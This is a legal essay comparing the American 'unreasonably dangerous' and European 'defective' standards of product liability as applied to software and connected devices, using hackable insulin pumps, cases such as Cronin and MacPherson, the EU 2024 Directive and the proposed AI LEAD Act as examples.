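# "Unreasonably dangerous" and "defective": two standards of product liability applied to software and connected devices

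## Danger, defect and liability for products: the background

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries that their products cause, but it has never covered every injury. Since 1965 many American courts have set the limit by asking whether a product was "unreasonably dangerous", meaning more dangerous than the ordinary consumer would contemplate. European courts ask whether it was "defective", meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Both standards developed around products such as cars, drugs and machinery, and courts now have to apply them to software and connected devices. The European Union's new product liability law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive), explicitly covers software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

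An insulin pump makes a good test case. People with diabetes wear this small computer, which feeds insulin through a thin tube under the skin and communicates by radio with a glucose meter. In June 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients about a group of older pumps made by Medtronic. According to the FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019), a stranger nearby could connect to one of these pumps and make it deliver too much insulin, which drives blood sugar dangerously low. The stranger could also stop delivery, which can lead to ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood. Medtronic could not fix the pumps with a software update, so it recalled them and offered other models to their US users, about 4,000 people according to the American Hospital Association (2019). The FDA knew of no patients harmed by such an attack.

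Such a pump is certainly dangerous, since a wrong dose of insulin can kill, and this would be true even of a pump with no radio. Whether it is unreasonably dangerous is harder to say. Few buyers would have contemplated a stranger controlling the pump, but it treated its wearers' diabetes, and the weakness had harmed nobody. Whether it is defective depends on how much protection against strangers a patient may expect from a medical device, and on whether a danger counts when only a wrongdoer can trigger it.

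### Negligence and strict liability

An injured person can base a claim on the manufacturer's conduct (negligence) or on the product itself (strict liability). In negligence, the claimant has to show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care, for example by skipping an inspection. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. Its classic American statement is section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of case law. InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness* reprints the section, under which a seller who "has exercised all possible care" may still be liable. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective when it left the seller's hands.

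One accident can support claims in both negligence and strict liability. Vargo, in *Products Liability* (1975), describes a used Ford Mustang with about 18,000 miles on it that accelerated out of control during a left turn. The driver blamed a carburettor spring, which Ford's own expert testified should have lasted at least 60,000 miles. Ford had neither tested nor inspected the spring, and the court held that this omission sustained the negligence claim. The jury could also conclude that the spring was defective and had caused the crash, which was enough for strict liability. Testing every spring it bought would have helped Ford only against the negligence claim.

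Claimants turned to strict liability because negligence claims were hard to win. They had to identify the defect, prove carelessness and answer the charge that they had been careless themselves. Claims for breach of warranty (a seller's express or implied promise about the goods) faced other obstacles, including disclaimers and deadlines for giving notice. Vargo reports that the usual argument for strict liability is that manufacturers can best bear the loss. They can insure themselves, or raise prices slightly to spread the cost of injuries over all their customers.

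Strict liability still requires proof of a defect. In another of Vargo's cases, a bottle of root beer exploded as its buyer picked it up from her kitchen floor. In 1974 a federal appeals court overturned the verdict she had won, because she had not shown what was wrong with the bottle. She had sued in negligence, but under strict liability too, an accident does not by itself prove a defect. Vargo accepted that rule but thought the court too demanding, since bottles do not ordinarily explode and a jury may infer a defect from that.

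### The three kinds of defect

The *Restatement (Third)* of 1997 sorts defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a rotten wheel on one car in a long run. A design defect is an unsafe feature of the design itself, so every unit has it. *Manufacturer's Negligence of Design or Directions for Use of a Product* (Noel, 1962) gives the example of a vaporiser that overheated after its water boiled away, in about forty-five minutes, and started a fire beside an infant's crib. The manufacturer had left out a switch that would have cut the current. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate instruction or warning. Noel's example is a planting machine towed behind a tractor. The manufacturer told users to fit a pipe that deflected the exhaust but did not tell them that the fumes were dangerous without it.

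The weakness in the Medtronic pumps seems to lie in their design. For most of the recalled models the FDA listed every software version, so no single pump had departed from its design. A patient might also claim that the manufacturer should have warned of the weakness earlier. Noel noticed that courts accepted warning claims more readily than challenges to a design. They did so because a new label costs little, while a judgment against a design may force the manufacturer to rebuild the product or withdraw it.

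### Why danger alone cannot be the test

A manufacturer that was liable for every danger in its products could sell very little. Knives cut people because they are sharp. A car in good working order can kill a pedestrian, and most medicines, including insulin, are poisonous at some dose. These are inherent dangers, risks that come with a product's normal nature or use, and often they can't be eliminated without giving up the product itself.

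Courts have long accepted that a manufacturer does not have to make its product "accident-proof", as Noel put it. In *Evans v General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court observed that carmakers know some of their cars will end up in the water, but nobody expects them to fit pontoons. By the same reasoning, the court excused General Motors from designing its cars with collisions in mind. Vargo thought that went much too far, because road accidents are so common that a carmaker ought to plan for them. Both accepted that a manufacturer need not answer for every danger, but they disagreed about which dangers it must answer for.

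Danger also fails as a test because products that look harmless can be badly designed. Noel reports one example, an aluminium lounge chair whose moving parts cut off a shopper's finger when he sat down in the store and rested his hand on the arm. The court let his claim go forward.

### "Inherently dangerous" and "unreasonably dangerous"

In the nineteenth century, courts instead used a product's danger to decide who could sue at all. A careless manufacturer was normally liable only to the person it had a contract with, a restriction lawyers call privity. In the English case *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), a mail coach broke down and lamed its driver. He could not sue the coach's supplier, whose contract was with the postmaster general.

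New York's highest court made an exception ten years later. A dealer named Winchester had sold a jar of belladonna, a deadly poison, labelled as extract of dandelion, a harmless medicine. The jar passed through two druggists before Mary Ann Thomas took a dose and became seriously ill. In *Thomas v Winchester* (1852), Chief Judge Ruggles agreed that a careless wagon-builder owes nothing to a stranger who later hires the wagon. But the false label had "put human life in imminent danger", and the person in danger was unlikely to be the druggist who bought the jar. Winchester therefore owed a duty of care to anyone who might take the poison.

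For the next sixty years courts argued over which other products to treat like poison. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), Donald MacPherson had been thrown from his Buick when a wheel with spokes of bad wood crumbled and the car collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from a supplier without inspecting it. Buick argued that the rule for poison extended only to explosives, weapons and other things whose normal function is to injure. Judge Cardozo replied that the court had already applied it to a painter's scaffold and a coffee urn, which have no such function. If a thing was "reasonably certain to place life and limb in peril when negligently made", and its maker knew that people other than the buyer would use it without new tests, the maker owed them care. The danger had to be probable, because almost anything can hurt someone if it is defective.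 Cardozo dismissed Buick's distinction between "inherently" and "imminently" dangerous things as a verbal nicety. British law followed in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), where Lord Macmillan called the poison case a sound decision and cited *MacPherson* as an advance on it.

Courts nevertheless kept using the old vocabulary. Noel collected decisions in which Wisconsin courts had refused to call sparklers, or a hay baler with exposed rollers, "inherently dangerous". In 1959, a Wisconsin court abandoned the label in a case about a harmful wood preservative. It reasoned that if judges asked what a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have done, they did not need to decide whether the product fell into a special class.

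"Inherently dangerous" describes a type of product. Courts used the label to decide whether a careless manufacturer owed a duty to people it had never dealt with. "Unreasonably dangerous", in section 402A, is a judgment about a product's condition when it leaves the seller, regardless of how careful the seller was. Properly made dynamite is inherently dangerous but not unreasonably so. A lounge chair that amputates fingers may well be unreasonably dangerous, even though lounge chairs are not an inherently dangerous type of product.

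The literature does not always separate negligence from strict liability. Vargo calls the rule about inherently dangerous things the "old strict liability", although Ruggles and Cardozo were both deciding negligence claims. Noel wrote of "unreasonable danger" three years before section 402A, but in a sense closer to carelessness. He meant a danger whose likelihood and gravity outweigh the burden of the precaution that would avoid it. That older sense helps explain why some lawyers believe the modern standards essentially weigh risks against benefits.

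An insulin pump is plainly a "thing of danger" under Cardozo's test, and its manufacturer owes a duty of care to the patient who wears it. The test does not determine how much protection the patient can demand, or from whom.

### How a security failure becomes an injury

A connected device is a physical product that contains software and communicates over a network. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security duties for manufacturers, covers a wider class of "products with digital elements" that includes software sold on its own. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can use, or "exploit". Security specialists also call a working method or code for doing this an "exploit".

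The radio link in the Medtronic pumps lacked proper authentication and authorisation, according to *Medtronic MiniMed 508 and Paradigm Series Insulin Pumps*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The pumps did not reliably check who was sending a command or whether the sender had any right to give it. An attacker within radio range could therefore inject false messages, or record genuine ones and replay them. CISA knew of no public exploit, judged that an attack would take a high level of skill, and ruled out an attack from a distance. Healio (2022) reported a second security warning about MiniMed pumps three years later, for a vulnerability that could be exploited only by someone close by while the user was pairing the pump with its other components.

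A false message causes bodily harm only when a machine acts on it. Engineers call machines that join computing to physical parts cyberphysical systems. In *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures*, Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja (2022) examine one example, the surgical robot. They call it a safety failure when the robot injures someone through internal breakdown or wear, and a security failure when an attacker compromises it. On a networked robot, one kind of failure leads to the other. In an experiment they describe, researchers delayed and altered the data travelling between operator and robot, and eventually took full control of the robot.

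Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, traced the same path through an automated insulin system, in which a sensor measures the patient's glucose, a controller calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The researchers ran glucose solution past a commercial sensor, varying the concentration to follow the blood sugar of a simulated patient, and passed the readings to an open-source controller. They then used their own phone app to replace the true readings with higher ones. The average error in the readings rose from 3.6 to 18.8 per cent, and the controller calculated a larger insulin dose than it had without the attack. The controller was working correctly, but with false readings, and in a real patient the extra insulin could have been life-threatening. The experiment used one virtual patient and one type of attack, so it is evidence that the path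 exists but provides little evidence of how often such attacks will happen.

An attacker may be able to compromise an infusion pump without changing the dose itself. *A modular risk management framework for integrating cybersecurity and patient safety* describes a hospital pump that security researchers examined in 2015. Someone on the hospital network could change the pump's upper and lower dose limits without authentication, and the clinician operating it would have seen no change.

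An ordinary fault that stops an insulin pump can cause the same high blood sugar as an attacker who stops it. In some versions of the software for another pump, the Tandem Mobi, a false reading of motor failure shut off the insulin. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025) records four serious injuries, and the manufacturer issued a software update. A year later, a different fault led to a second recall of Mobi pumps: false alarms for blocked tubing suspended insulin delivery. By 28 October 2026 the manufacturer had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps Over False Occlusion Alarms* (2026). By contrast, no injuries from the Medtronic vulnerability had been reported when the FDA issued its warning.

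Lawyers hold three views of the liability standard for such products. One is that a product must be unreasonably dangerous before its maker is strictly liable. Another is that it need only lack the safety people are entitled to expect. The third is that both standards amount to weighing risks against benefits. These views are tested in disputes over whether a known danger can be a defect, whether harm has to be frequent, whether recurring vulnerabilities make a connected device defective, and how liability is affected when an attacker causes the injury.

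## The first view: a product must be unreasonably dangerous

The view that a product must be unreasonably dangerous comes from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, practising lawyers and professors, published this section in 1965. It makes a seller liable for physical harm if the seller sells a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the people who use it or to their property. The seller must be in the business of selling such products, and the product must reach the user without substantial change. The injured person does not need to have bought the product.

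Neither "defective condition" nor "unreasonably dangerous" has an obvious meaning, so the drafters added official comments. Under comment g, a condition is defective if the consumer does not contemplate it and it will be unreasonably dangerous to him. Under comment i, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an "ordinary consumer" with the community's common knowledge about the product would contemplate. Because comment g uses comment i's term, the whole standard depends on what ordinary buyers know.

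### Good whiskey and bad whiskey

The drafters illustrated the test with pairs of products, which InDret reprints. Good whiskey makes some people drunk and is especially dangerous to alcoholics, but it is not unreasonably dangerous, because everyone knows what whiskey does. Whiskey with a dangerous amount of fusel oil, a by-product of fermentation, is unreasonably dangerous. Good tobacco passes the test even though smoking may be harmful, while tobacco containing "something like marijuana" may fail it. Good butter passes even if it clogs the arteries and leads to heart attacks, but butter contaminated with poisonous fish oil does not. Ordinary sugar also passes, although the drafters called it "a deadly poison to diabetics".

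The test measures how far a product's danger exceeds what people already know about it. The drafters did not ask which product in each pair does more harm, and good tobacco has surely killed more people than contaminated tobacco ever will. Because the test uses the knowledge of people in general, a buyer who did not know that whiskey intoxicates would still lose.

People who wear insulin pumps know that too much insulin can kill, so an overdose that a patient programs by mistake is like the drunkenness that follows good whiskey. An overdose sent by a stranger's radio is more like the harm from fusel oil in bad whiskey, at least until warnings about such attacks become common knowledge. The comparison is limited, though, because the bad whiskey, tobacco and butter all contain something that does not belong there, and anyone can compare them with a good specimen. The weakness in the Medtronic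 pumps seems to have been part of their design, so there was no good specimen of the same model. Ordinary buyers also have no definite idea of how a pump should check the commands it receives.

The history of section 402A explains why its examples fit designs so badly. The American Law Institute's 1961 draft covered only food. A 1962 draft added products for "intimate bodily use", such as hair dye, and the drafters extended the rule to all products in 1964. Pushaw (2025), in *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability*, recounts legal scholar George Priest's research on the drafters' debates and writings. Priest counted 54 examples in the comments and found that 51 concerned manufacturing defects, though he acknowledged that the other three concerned designs or warnings. He argued that the drafters included the words about the ordinary consumer to limit liability and protect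 sellers of products with familiar risks. Courts then turned the limit into a standard for judging designs, which Priest considered "a standard virtually without content". Other scholars deny that the drafters wanted to leave designs out, but Pushaw agrees with Priest.

### Prosser's reason for the phrase

Products such as butter, drugs, whiskey and cars injure people even when nothing is wrong with them. In *Strict Liability to the Consumer in California* (1966), William Prosser, the law professor who led the drafting, suggested that the drafters had added "unreasonably dangerous" so that the makers of such products would not become "automatically responsible for all the harm that such things do in the world". The Supreme Court of California later quoted those words.

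Prosser had good reason to worry, because if a jury could call the cholesterol in butter a defect, dairies would have to pay for some of the country's heart attacks and could avoid that liability only by giving up butter. Under the "unreasonably dangerous" standard, jurors must look for something worse than the familiar hazard. The law review note *Strict Products Liability in Tort and the Meaning of "Unreasonably Dangerous" Defects* (1974) makes the same point with a pocket knife, which is defective if its catch fails to keep the blade closed but not because the blade is sharp.

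The drafters applied similar reasoning to medicines. Comment k deals with "unavoidably unsafe" products, which nobody yet knows how to make safe for their ordinary use. Its example is the rabies vaccine, which can cause serious harm but prevents a disease that is far worse. Such a product is neither defective nor unreasonably dangerous if the manufacturer prepares it properly and gives adequate directions and warnings.

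These points justify limiting strict liability, but not requiring the claimant to prove unreasonable danger as well as a defect. In 1972 California's highest court decided that this additional requirement did more harm than good.

### *Cronin* and the bread van

William Cronin drove a delivery van for a bakery in Stockton, California. On 3 October 1966 he was overtaking a pick-up truck on a country road when its driver suddenly turned left. The vehicles collided, and the van ran into a ditch. An aluminium hasp (a fastening) behind the driver's seat was supposed to hold the loaded bread trays in place, but it broke. The trays shot forward, struck Cronin in the back and threw him through the windscreen.

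Cronin sued J.B.E. Olson Corporation, which had supplied the van to a dealer nine years earlier. His expert testified that the hasp was extremely porous, full of holes, voids and cracks that long use could not explain, and that a sound hasp would have held the trays. The jury awarded Cronin $45,000 against Olson but found for the dealer.

Olson appealed. In *Cronin v J.B.E. Olson Corp* (1972), the Supreme Court of California first addressed Olson's challenges to the evidence. Olson argued that the van was for "normal" driving, which does not include collisions, and that the hasp had not caused this one. The court replied that vehicle manufacturers must expect accidents, contrary to the federal court's holding in *Evans v General Motors*. It also held that the hasp need not have caused the collision, as long as its weakness was a substantial factor in Cronin's injuries.

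Olson's remaining argument was that the trial judge had wrongly refused to tell jurors that Cronin must prove that the defect made the van unreasonably dangerous. Without that requirement, Olson said, a seller would be absolutely liable for any injury that its product caused in its intended use, however insignificant the risk from the defect and however freakish the accident. This argument is harder to answer than Prosser's because it concerns products that are actually defective. A flaw may be so slight that it almost never hurts anyone, and a seller could fairly object to paying when, by bad luck, it does.

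Justice Sullivan, writing for a unanimous court, rejected the argument. He started from *Greenman v Yuba Power Products* (1963), the decision that established strict product liability in California. A piece of wood had flown out of a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, and injured Greenman while he was using it. He had to prove only that a defect he was unaware of had made the tool unsafe for its intended use. The phrase "unreasonably dangerous" entered California law after 1965, "without fanfare", as judges began to cite *Greenman* and section 402A together as though the two rules were identical.

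Sullivan objected that the phrase "unreasonably dangerous" "rings of negligence". If ordinary consumers expected a Shopsmith to loosen its grip on the wood now and then, another user with Greenman's injury might lose his case, even if he hadn't expected it himself. Sullivan cited several scholars who had noticed that section 402A rarely led to a different result from negligence. But California had adopted strict liability to spare injured people the difficulties of proving negligence.

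Sullivan was also afraid that jurors would take section 402A literally and decide first whether the product was defective and then whether it was unreasonably dangerous. Having to win both findings would make it harder for a claimant to succeed. He did not think a judge could solve the problem by telling jurors to make a single finding, because the phrase "unreasonably dangerous" would still suggest negligence to them.

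On absolute liability, Sullivan agreed that sellers should not become insurers of their products. He thought they were protected enough because a claimant still had to prove a defect and show that it was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning one closely enough connected with it to justify liability. He also refused to set a higher standard for design defects than for manufacturing defects. A hasp might break because a worker welded it badly, which is a manufacturing defect, or because a designer chose cheap metal that is difficult to weld, which is a design defect. Injured people often cannot tell which happened, and Sullivan did not want to give "clever counsel" a distinction to argue over.

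Cronin would probably have won under either rule, because no buyer of a bread van would expect a fastening to be full of holes. The decision mattered more to later claimants, especially those injured by a danger that ordinary buyers already knew about.

### Other courts divide

After *Cronin*, product liability in California depended on the word "defect", which the court had not defined. Swartz (1983), in *The Concepts of "Defective Condition" and "Unreasonably Dangerous" in Products Liability Law*, quotes the committee that drafted the state's model jury instructions as complaining that it had no precedent from which to write a definition. The court did not define design defects until 1978, in *Barker v Lull*, with a two-part test that includes weighing risks and benefits.

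Coleman (1973), in *Products Liability—Strict Liability in Tort*, defended the decision by arguing that "unreasonably dangerous" had never protected anyone. Butter and rabies vaccine are not defective if their makers prepare them properly and give any necessary warnings, so their makers are safe without the phrase. He also answered Olson's point about slight risks. A car whose paint blisters in the sun is defective without being unreasonably dangerous, but blistered paint does not normally injure anyone. Coleman found it hard to imagine that a court would consider a defect's risk foreseeable enough to treat the defect as the proximate cause of an injury, but not call it unreasonably dangerous.

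His argument answers Prosser's butter example more convincingly than Olson's point about slight risks. Almost all software contains minor errors. Suppose an insulin pump shows the wrong date and a patient is harmed through some unlikely misunderstanding. Under section 402A, the manufacturer could argue directly that the error was too trivial to make the pump unreasonably dangerous. Under *Cronin*, it would have to argue that a wrong date is not a defect, or that its connection with the injury is too remote. The result may well be the same, but only if jurors use the proximate cause requirement to reject claims based on trivial defects.

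Some courts followed California. In *Glass v Ford Motor Co* (1973), a driver lost control of her car, allegedly because of flawed metal in a strut connected to the steering. The New Jersey trial court dropped "unreasonably dangerous" from the test, reasoning that jurors who had to weigh reasonableness would be applying negligence law again. The state's supreme court also abandoned the phrase in 1979. Washington's highest court instead required claimants to prove that a product was "not reasonably safe" and made proof of a defect optional, because it found the word "defect" unsuitable in many design disputes.

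Most courts kept the phrase "unreasonably dangerous." Swartz lists decisions from Arizona, Illinois, Iowa, Montana, Texas and several other states. The Arizona court valued the phrase as a way to limit liability where the user had misused the product or the danger was obvious. The Iowa Supreme Court denied that the phrase brought negligence into strict liability.

Wisconsin's experience suggests that Sullivan was right to worry about a two-step burden. When the state's supreme court adopted section 402A in 1967, it listed the defective condition and the unreasonable danger as separate things for the claimant to prove. The state's model jury instructions also separated the two, telling jurors that a product was defective if it was not reasonably fit for its ordinary purposes, then asking whether the defect made it more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. A claimant could therefore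 prove that a product was unfit for its purpose and still lose on the second question.

The ordinary-consumer test is hardest on people injured by obvious dangers. *Stenberg v Beatrice Foods* (1978) concerned a grain auger, a rotating screw that moves grain, with no shield over its intake. The manufacturer argued that any user could see the danger and must have contemplated it. Montana's supreme court did not want to follow *Cronin*, but it conceded that the usual definition made it "virtually impossible for an open and obvious condition to be unreasonably dangerous". It therefore concluded that judges should not give jurors that definition when the danger is obvious. A hidden weakness in a pump's radio link does not raise this problem, because the patient cannot see it. But a manufacturer could try to create the same defence by publishing its device's weaknesses until every buyer knew of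 them.

### The Danish rule on dangerous products

Danish law contains a similar distinction, although Denmark is not a common-law country. Danish courts developed their own product liability rules before the 1985 Directive, building on older principles of compensation between people who have no contract. In a 1960 case, two hospital patients successfully sued the manufacturer of the oxygen machines that had injured them, even though someone else had bought the machines.

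As Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja explain the judge-made rules, a product is "dangerous" if it can injure its user or anyone else, but defective only if it is "unreasonably dangerous". Their example is candy, which, like the good butter in comment i, can damage the health of people who eat too much of it but is not unreasonably dangerous for that reason.

The same reasoning gives an awkward result for connected devices. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja hold that any networked device is dangerous to a patient because it has known vulnerabilities that people can abuse. But they doubt that the danger is unreasonable, because they believe an unreasonable risk has to be common. They therefore recommend that the injured patient rely on the Directive's concept of a defect, yet they add that "defective" and "unreasonably dangerous" are interchangeable. The two terms can hardly be interchangeable if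 a cyberattack can reveal a defect but not an unreasonable danger, since a patient's claim may then depend on which term the court applies.

Most injured patients must rely on the Directive rather than the Danish judge-made rules. In *González Sánchez* (C-183/00), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2002 against Spanish product liability rules that were more favourable to consumers than the 1985 Directive. Member states may not keep competing rules of this kind for claims that the Directive covers. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja conclude that a patient can use the Danish rules only for a surgical robot outside the Directive, such as one built entirely to order or one that nobody can move without destroying it.

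Danish practitioners, who also consider property damage, describe a wider role for judge-made rules. According to Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, the Danish Product Liability Act covers personal injuries and damage to consumers' property, while judge-made law covers other losses, such as damage to commercial property. Legal 500's *Product Liability* (2024) adds that the judge-made rules treat services as products too. If a faulty infusion pump caught fire in a hospital, a burned patient would claim under the Act, but the hospital would rely on judge-made law to claim for its ruined equipment. The patient would have to show that the pump lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, while the hospital's claim could still depend on the older test of whether the pump was unreasonably dangerous.

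The 2024 Directive will not end this division. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement the Directive, and CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026) reports that the Danish Ministry of Justice published a draft of a new Product Liability Act on 9 January 2026. *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, another Chambers guide, predicts that the judge-made rules will remain in force beside the new Act, particularly for damage to commercial property.

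### The AI LEAD Act

On 29 September 2025, US senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), Senate bill S. 2937, which would write the 1965 phrase "unreasonably dangerous" into a federal law on software. The bill would let people sue the developers of artificial intelligence systems in federal court. Its definition of such a system covers any software that makes or helps to make predictions, recommendations or decisions by "algorithmic or computational methods", including software built into other hardware. The controller that calculates doses in an automated insulin system would almost certainly qualify.

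Under the bill, a claimant could win by proving careless design, a careless failure to warn, or breach of an express warranty, or could rely on strict liability. For strict liability, the system must have been in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" during foreseeable use or misuse. As under section 402A, developers would still be liable even if they had taken all possible care. The bill covers more kinds of harm than section 402A does, including financial loss, damage to reputation and mental anguish.

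The bill defines twelve terms, but not "defective condition" or "unreasonably dangerous". Judges would probably turn to comment i and ask what the ordinary consumer contemplates. For new kinds of software, consumers may have no common knowledge to measure the danger against.

The drafting also revives the dispute in *Cronin* over whether a claimant must prove both that a product was defective and that it was unreasonably dangerous, or only one of these. The operative words are "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", with no conjunction. But the heading of the subsection on strict liability refers to "unreasonably dangerous or defective" products, as does the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Section by Section*. A claimant would need to prove only one of the two if "or" is right, but both if a court reads the operative words as the Wisconsin court read section 402A.

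Under the bill, a claimant who alleges that a system is "unreasonably dangerous because of a defective design" would have to prove that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative design, unless the design is "manifestly unreasonable". The *Restatement (Third)* has a similar requirement. The bill attaches this rule to its provision on careless design, which does not contain the words "unreasonably dangerous", so it is unclear whether someone suing in strict liability over a design would also have to prove an alternative. The bill thus uses the phrase in connection with both negligence and strict liability, a mixture that Sullivan had wanted to remove from California law.

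The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), written by lawyers for manufacturers, points out another gap in the bill, which has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. Claimants with a faulty copy of a program would presumably have to use the strict liability provision. That use would at least resemble the purpose Priest attributed to section 402A. In California, claimants might do better under state law, because the bill would displace state rules only where they conflict with it and would let states keep stronger protections.

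None of this is law. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists no later action. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts put forward another proposal, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

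### What the jury decided in *K.G.M.*

The best-known recent American verdict on software design did not depend on the phrase "unreasonably dangerous". A 20-year-old woman, identified in court as K.G.M., sued Meta over Instagram and Google's YouTube, saying that she had become addicted to both platforms as a child and that this had worsened her mental health problems. On 25 March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found both companies liable after deliberating for more than 40 hours over nine days (Fortune, 2026).

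The jury answered seven questions about each company. The first two on the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) were whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and whether its negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M. The other five concerned warnings. Jurors had to decide whether Meta knew, or should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way, and that users would not realise the danger. They also had to decide whether Meta failed to give an adequate warning, whether a reasonable platform designer or operator would have given one, and whether the failure was a substantial factor in the harm. The questions on *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) are the same. The jury answered yes to all of them, by ten votes to two each time, according to Good Morning America (2026).

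Neither form contains the word "defect" or the phrase "unreasonably dangerous". The jury judged what the companies had done and what they should have known, which are questions of negligence. The question whether users would realise the danger comes closest to comment i, which also depends on what people know about a product. But a product can fail the comment i test even if its maker could not have known about the danger, whereas the *K.G.M.* jury had to find that each company knew, or should have known, that its users were unaware of the danger. Lawyers can fairly cite the verdict as proof that a jury will hold companies liable for the design of software, but it does not establish that Instagram or YouTube was defective under section 402A, or even that either platform is a product.

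The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). On 9 June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that she also rejected their defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects online platforms from many claims over what their users post. Both companies have appealed, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

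## The second view: a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect

The *K.G.M.* jury judged what Meta and Google had done, whereas a European court hearing a product liability case would judge Instagram and YouTube themselves, if it accepted that they were products. It would ask whether they offered the safety that people are entitled to expect, and would not need to find that the companies had been careless or the danger unreasonable.

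This standard comes from Article 6 of the 1985 Directive. It required courts to take all circumstances into account, including how the producer presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and when the producer put it into circulation. A product did not become defective merely because a better one appeared later.

Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) keeps the old definition and adds that a product is also defective if it lacks the safety "required under Union or national law". It also expands the list of circumstances from three to nine, largely because of software and products that communicate with each other.

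### What "entitled to expect" means

Courts judge a product by the safety the public is justified in expecting, whatever people actually believe. According to recital 30, one of the numbered paragraphs that introduce the European Union's directive and help courts interpret it, the analysis must be objective and must refer to "the public at large", so courts disregard what any particular person expects. The standard does not change because one patient believes that insulin pumps never fail or another assumes that hackers get into everything. An opinion poll would not determine the standard either, since most people may expect too much or too little.

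Recital 30 also distinguishes safety from usefulness. An app that takes a minute to draw a graph of last week's glucose readings is poor, but its slowness makes it defective only if it endangers somebody. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) links this rule to the kinds of harm that the 2024 Directive covers, which are death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of private data. If uselessness alone were a defect, buyers could claim for purely financial losses.

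The standard is objective, but it varies by product. Under Recital 30, life-sustaining medical devices justify particularly high safety expectations because they carry an especially high risk. People are therefore entitled to expect more safety from an insulin pump than from a pedometer.

### Safety that the law requires

The new alternative gives claimants a more definite standard to rely on. Suppose a safety regulation requires dosing apps to check who is sending a command, and one app does not. An injured patient can point to the missing check without first persuading the court that the public is entitled to expect it. The European Law Institute thinks this may make defects easier to prove wherever the law sets specific safety requirements for software.

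A product that meets every legal requirement is still defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Under Article 11, legal compliance excuses the manufacturer only if complying caused the defect, for example because a regulation required the unsafe feature.

It is less clear whether a breach of a safety requirement is enough to prove a defect. Under Article 7(1), a product that lacks the safety required by law is defective, with no further inquiry. But Article 7(2) lists safety requirements as only one circumstance among several, and under Article 10 a breach of certain mandatory requirements creates only a presumption of defect, which the manufacturer may rebut. These provisions may be consistent if some breaches, such as an incorrect postal address on a label, leave the product as safe as the law requires. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

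### The nine circumstances

Courts must consider all the circumstances, so the nine in Article 7(2) are not a complete list.

Point (a) covers the product's presentation and characteristics, including its design, labelling and instructions. Suppose a dosing app displays blood glucose without its unit. Some countries measure glucose in milligrams per decilitre and others in millimoles per litre, and the figure in milligrams is about 18 times as high. A patient who misreads the display could take a dangerous dose even if the sensor measured correctly.

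Point (b) is reasonably foreseeable use. According to recital 31, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable, such as the mistakes of distracted people or children. When a dosing app responds slowly, users tap the button again. If the app then delivers the dose twice, it may well be defective, even if the manual told users to tap once.

Point (c) concerns products that learn or acquire new features after release. An insulin controller might learn to give higher doses during a week when its user has flu, then keep giving them after the user recovers. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The European Law Institute concludes that such a manufacturer could not defend itself by arguing that the product was not defective when it reached the market.

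Point (d) is the foreseeable effect of other products on the product in question, including products connected to it. After an attack like the one Bird and colleagues tested on an insulin controller, a court could ask whether people are entitled to expect the controller to reject implausible glucose readings, even from another company's sensor. The European Law Institute reads this point as extending to protection against corrupt data.

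Point (e) sets the date by which courts judge the product. This is normally the date the product reached the market, but if the manufacturer kept control afterwards, it is the date that control ended. A manufacturer that can still supply updates has control. If a company launches a pump app in 2027 and can update it until 2032, a court may hold the app to the safety that people are entitled to expect in 2032.

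Point (f) covers any relevant safety requirement, including cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. A rule that pumps must verify the sender of each command would be such a requirement, and the Medtronic pumps would not have met it.

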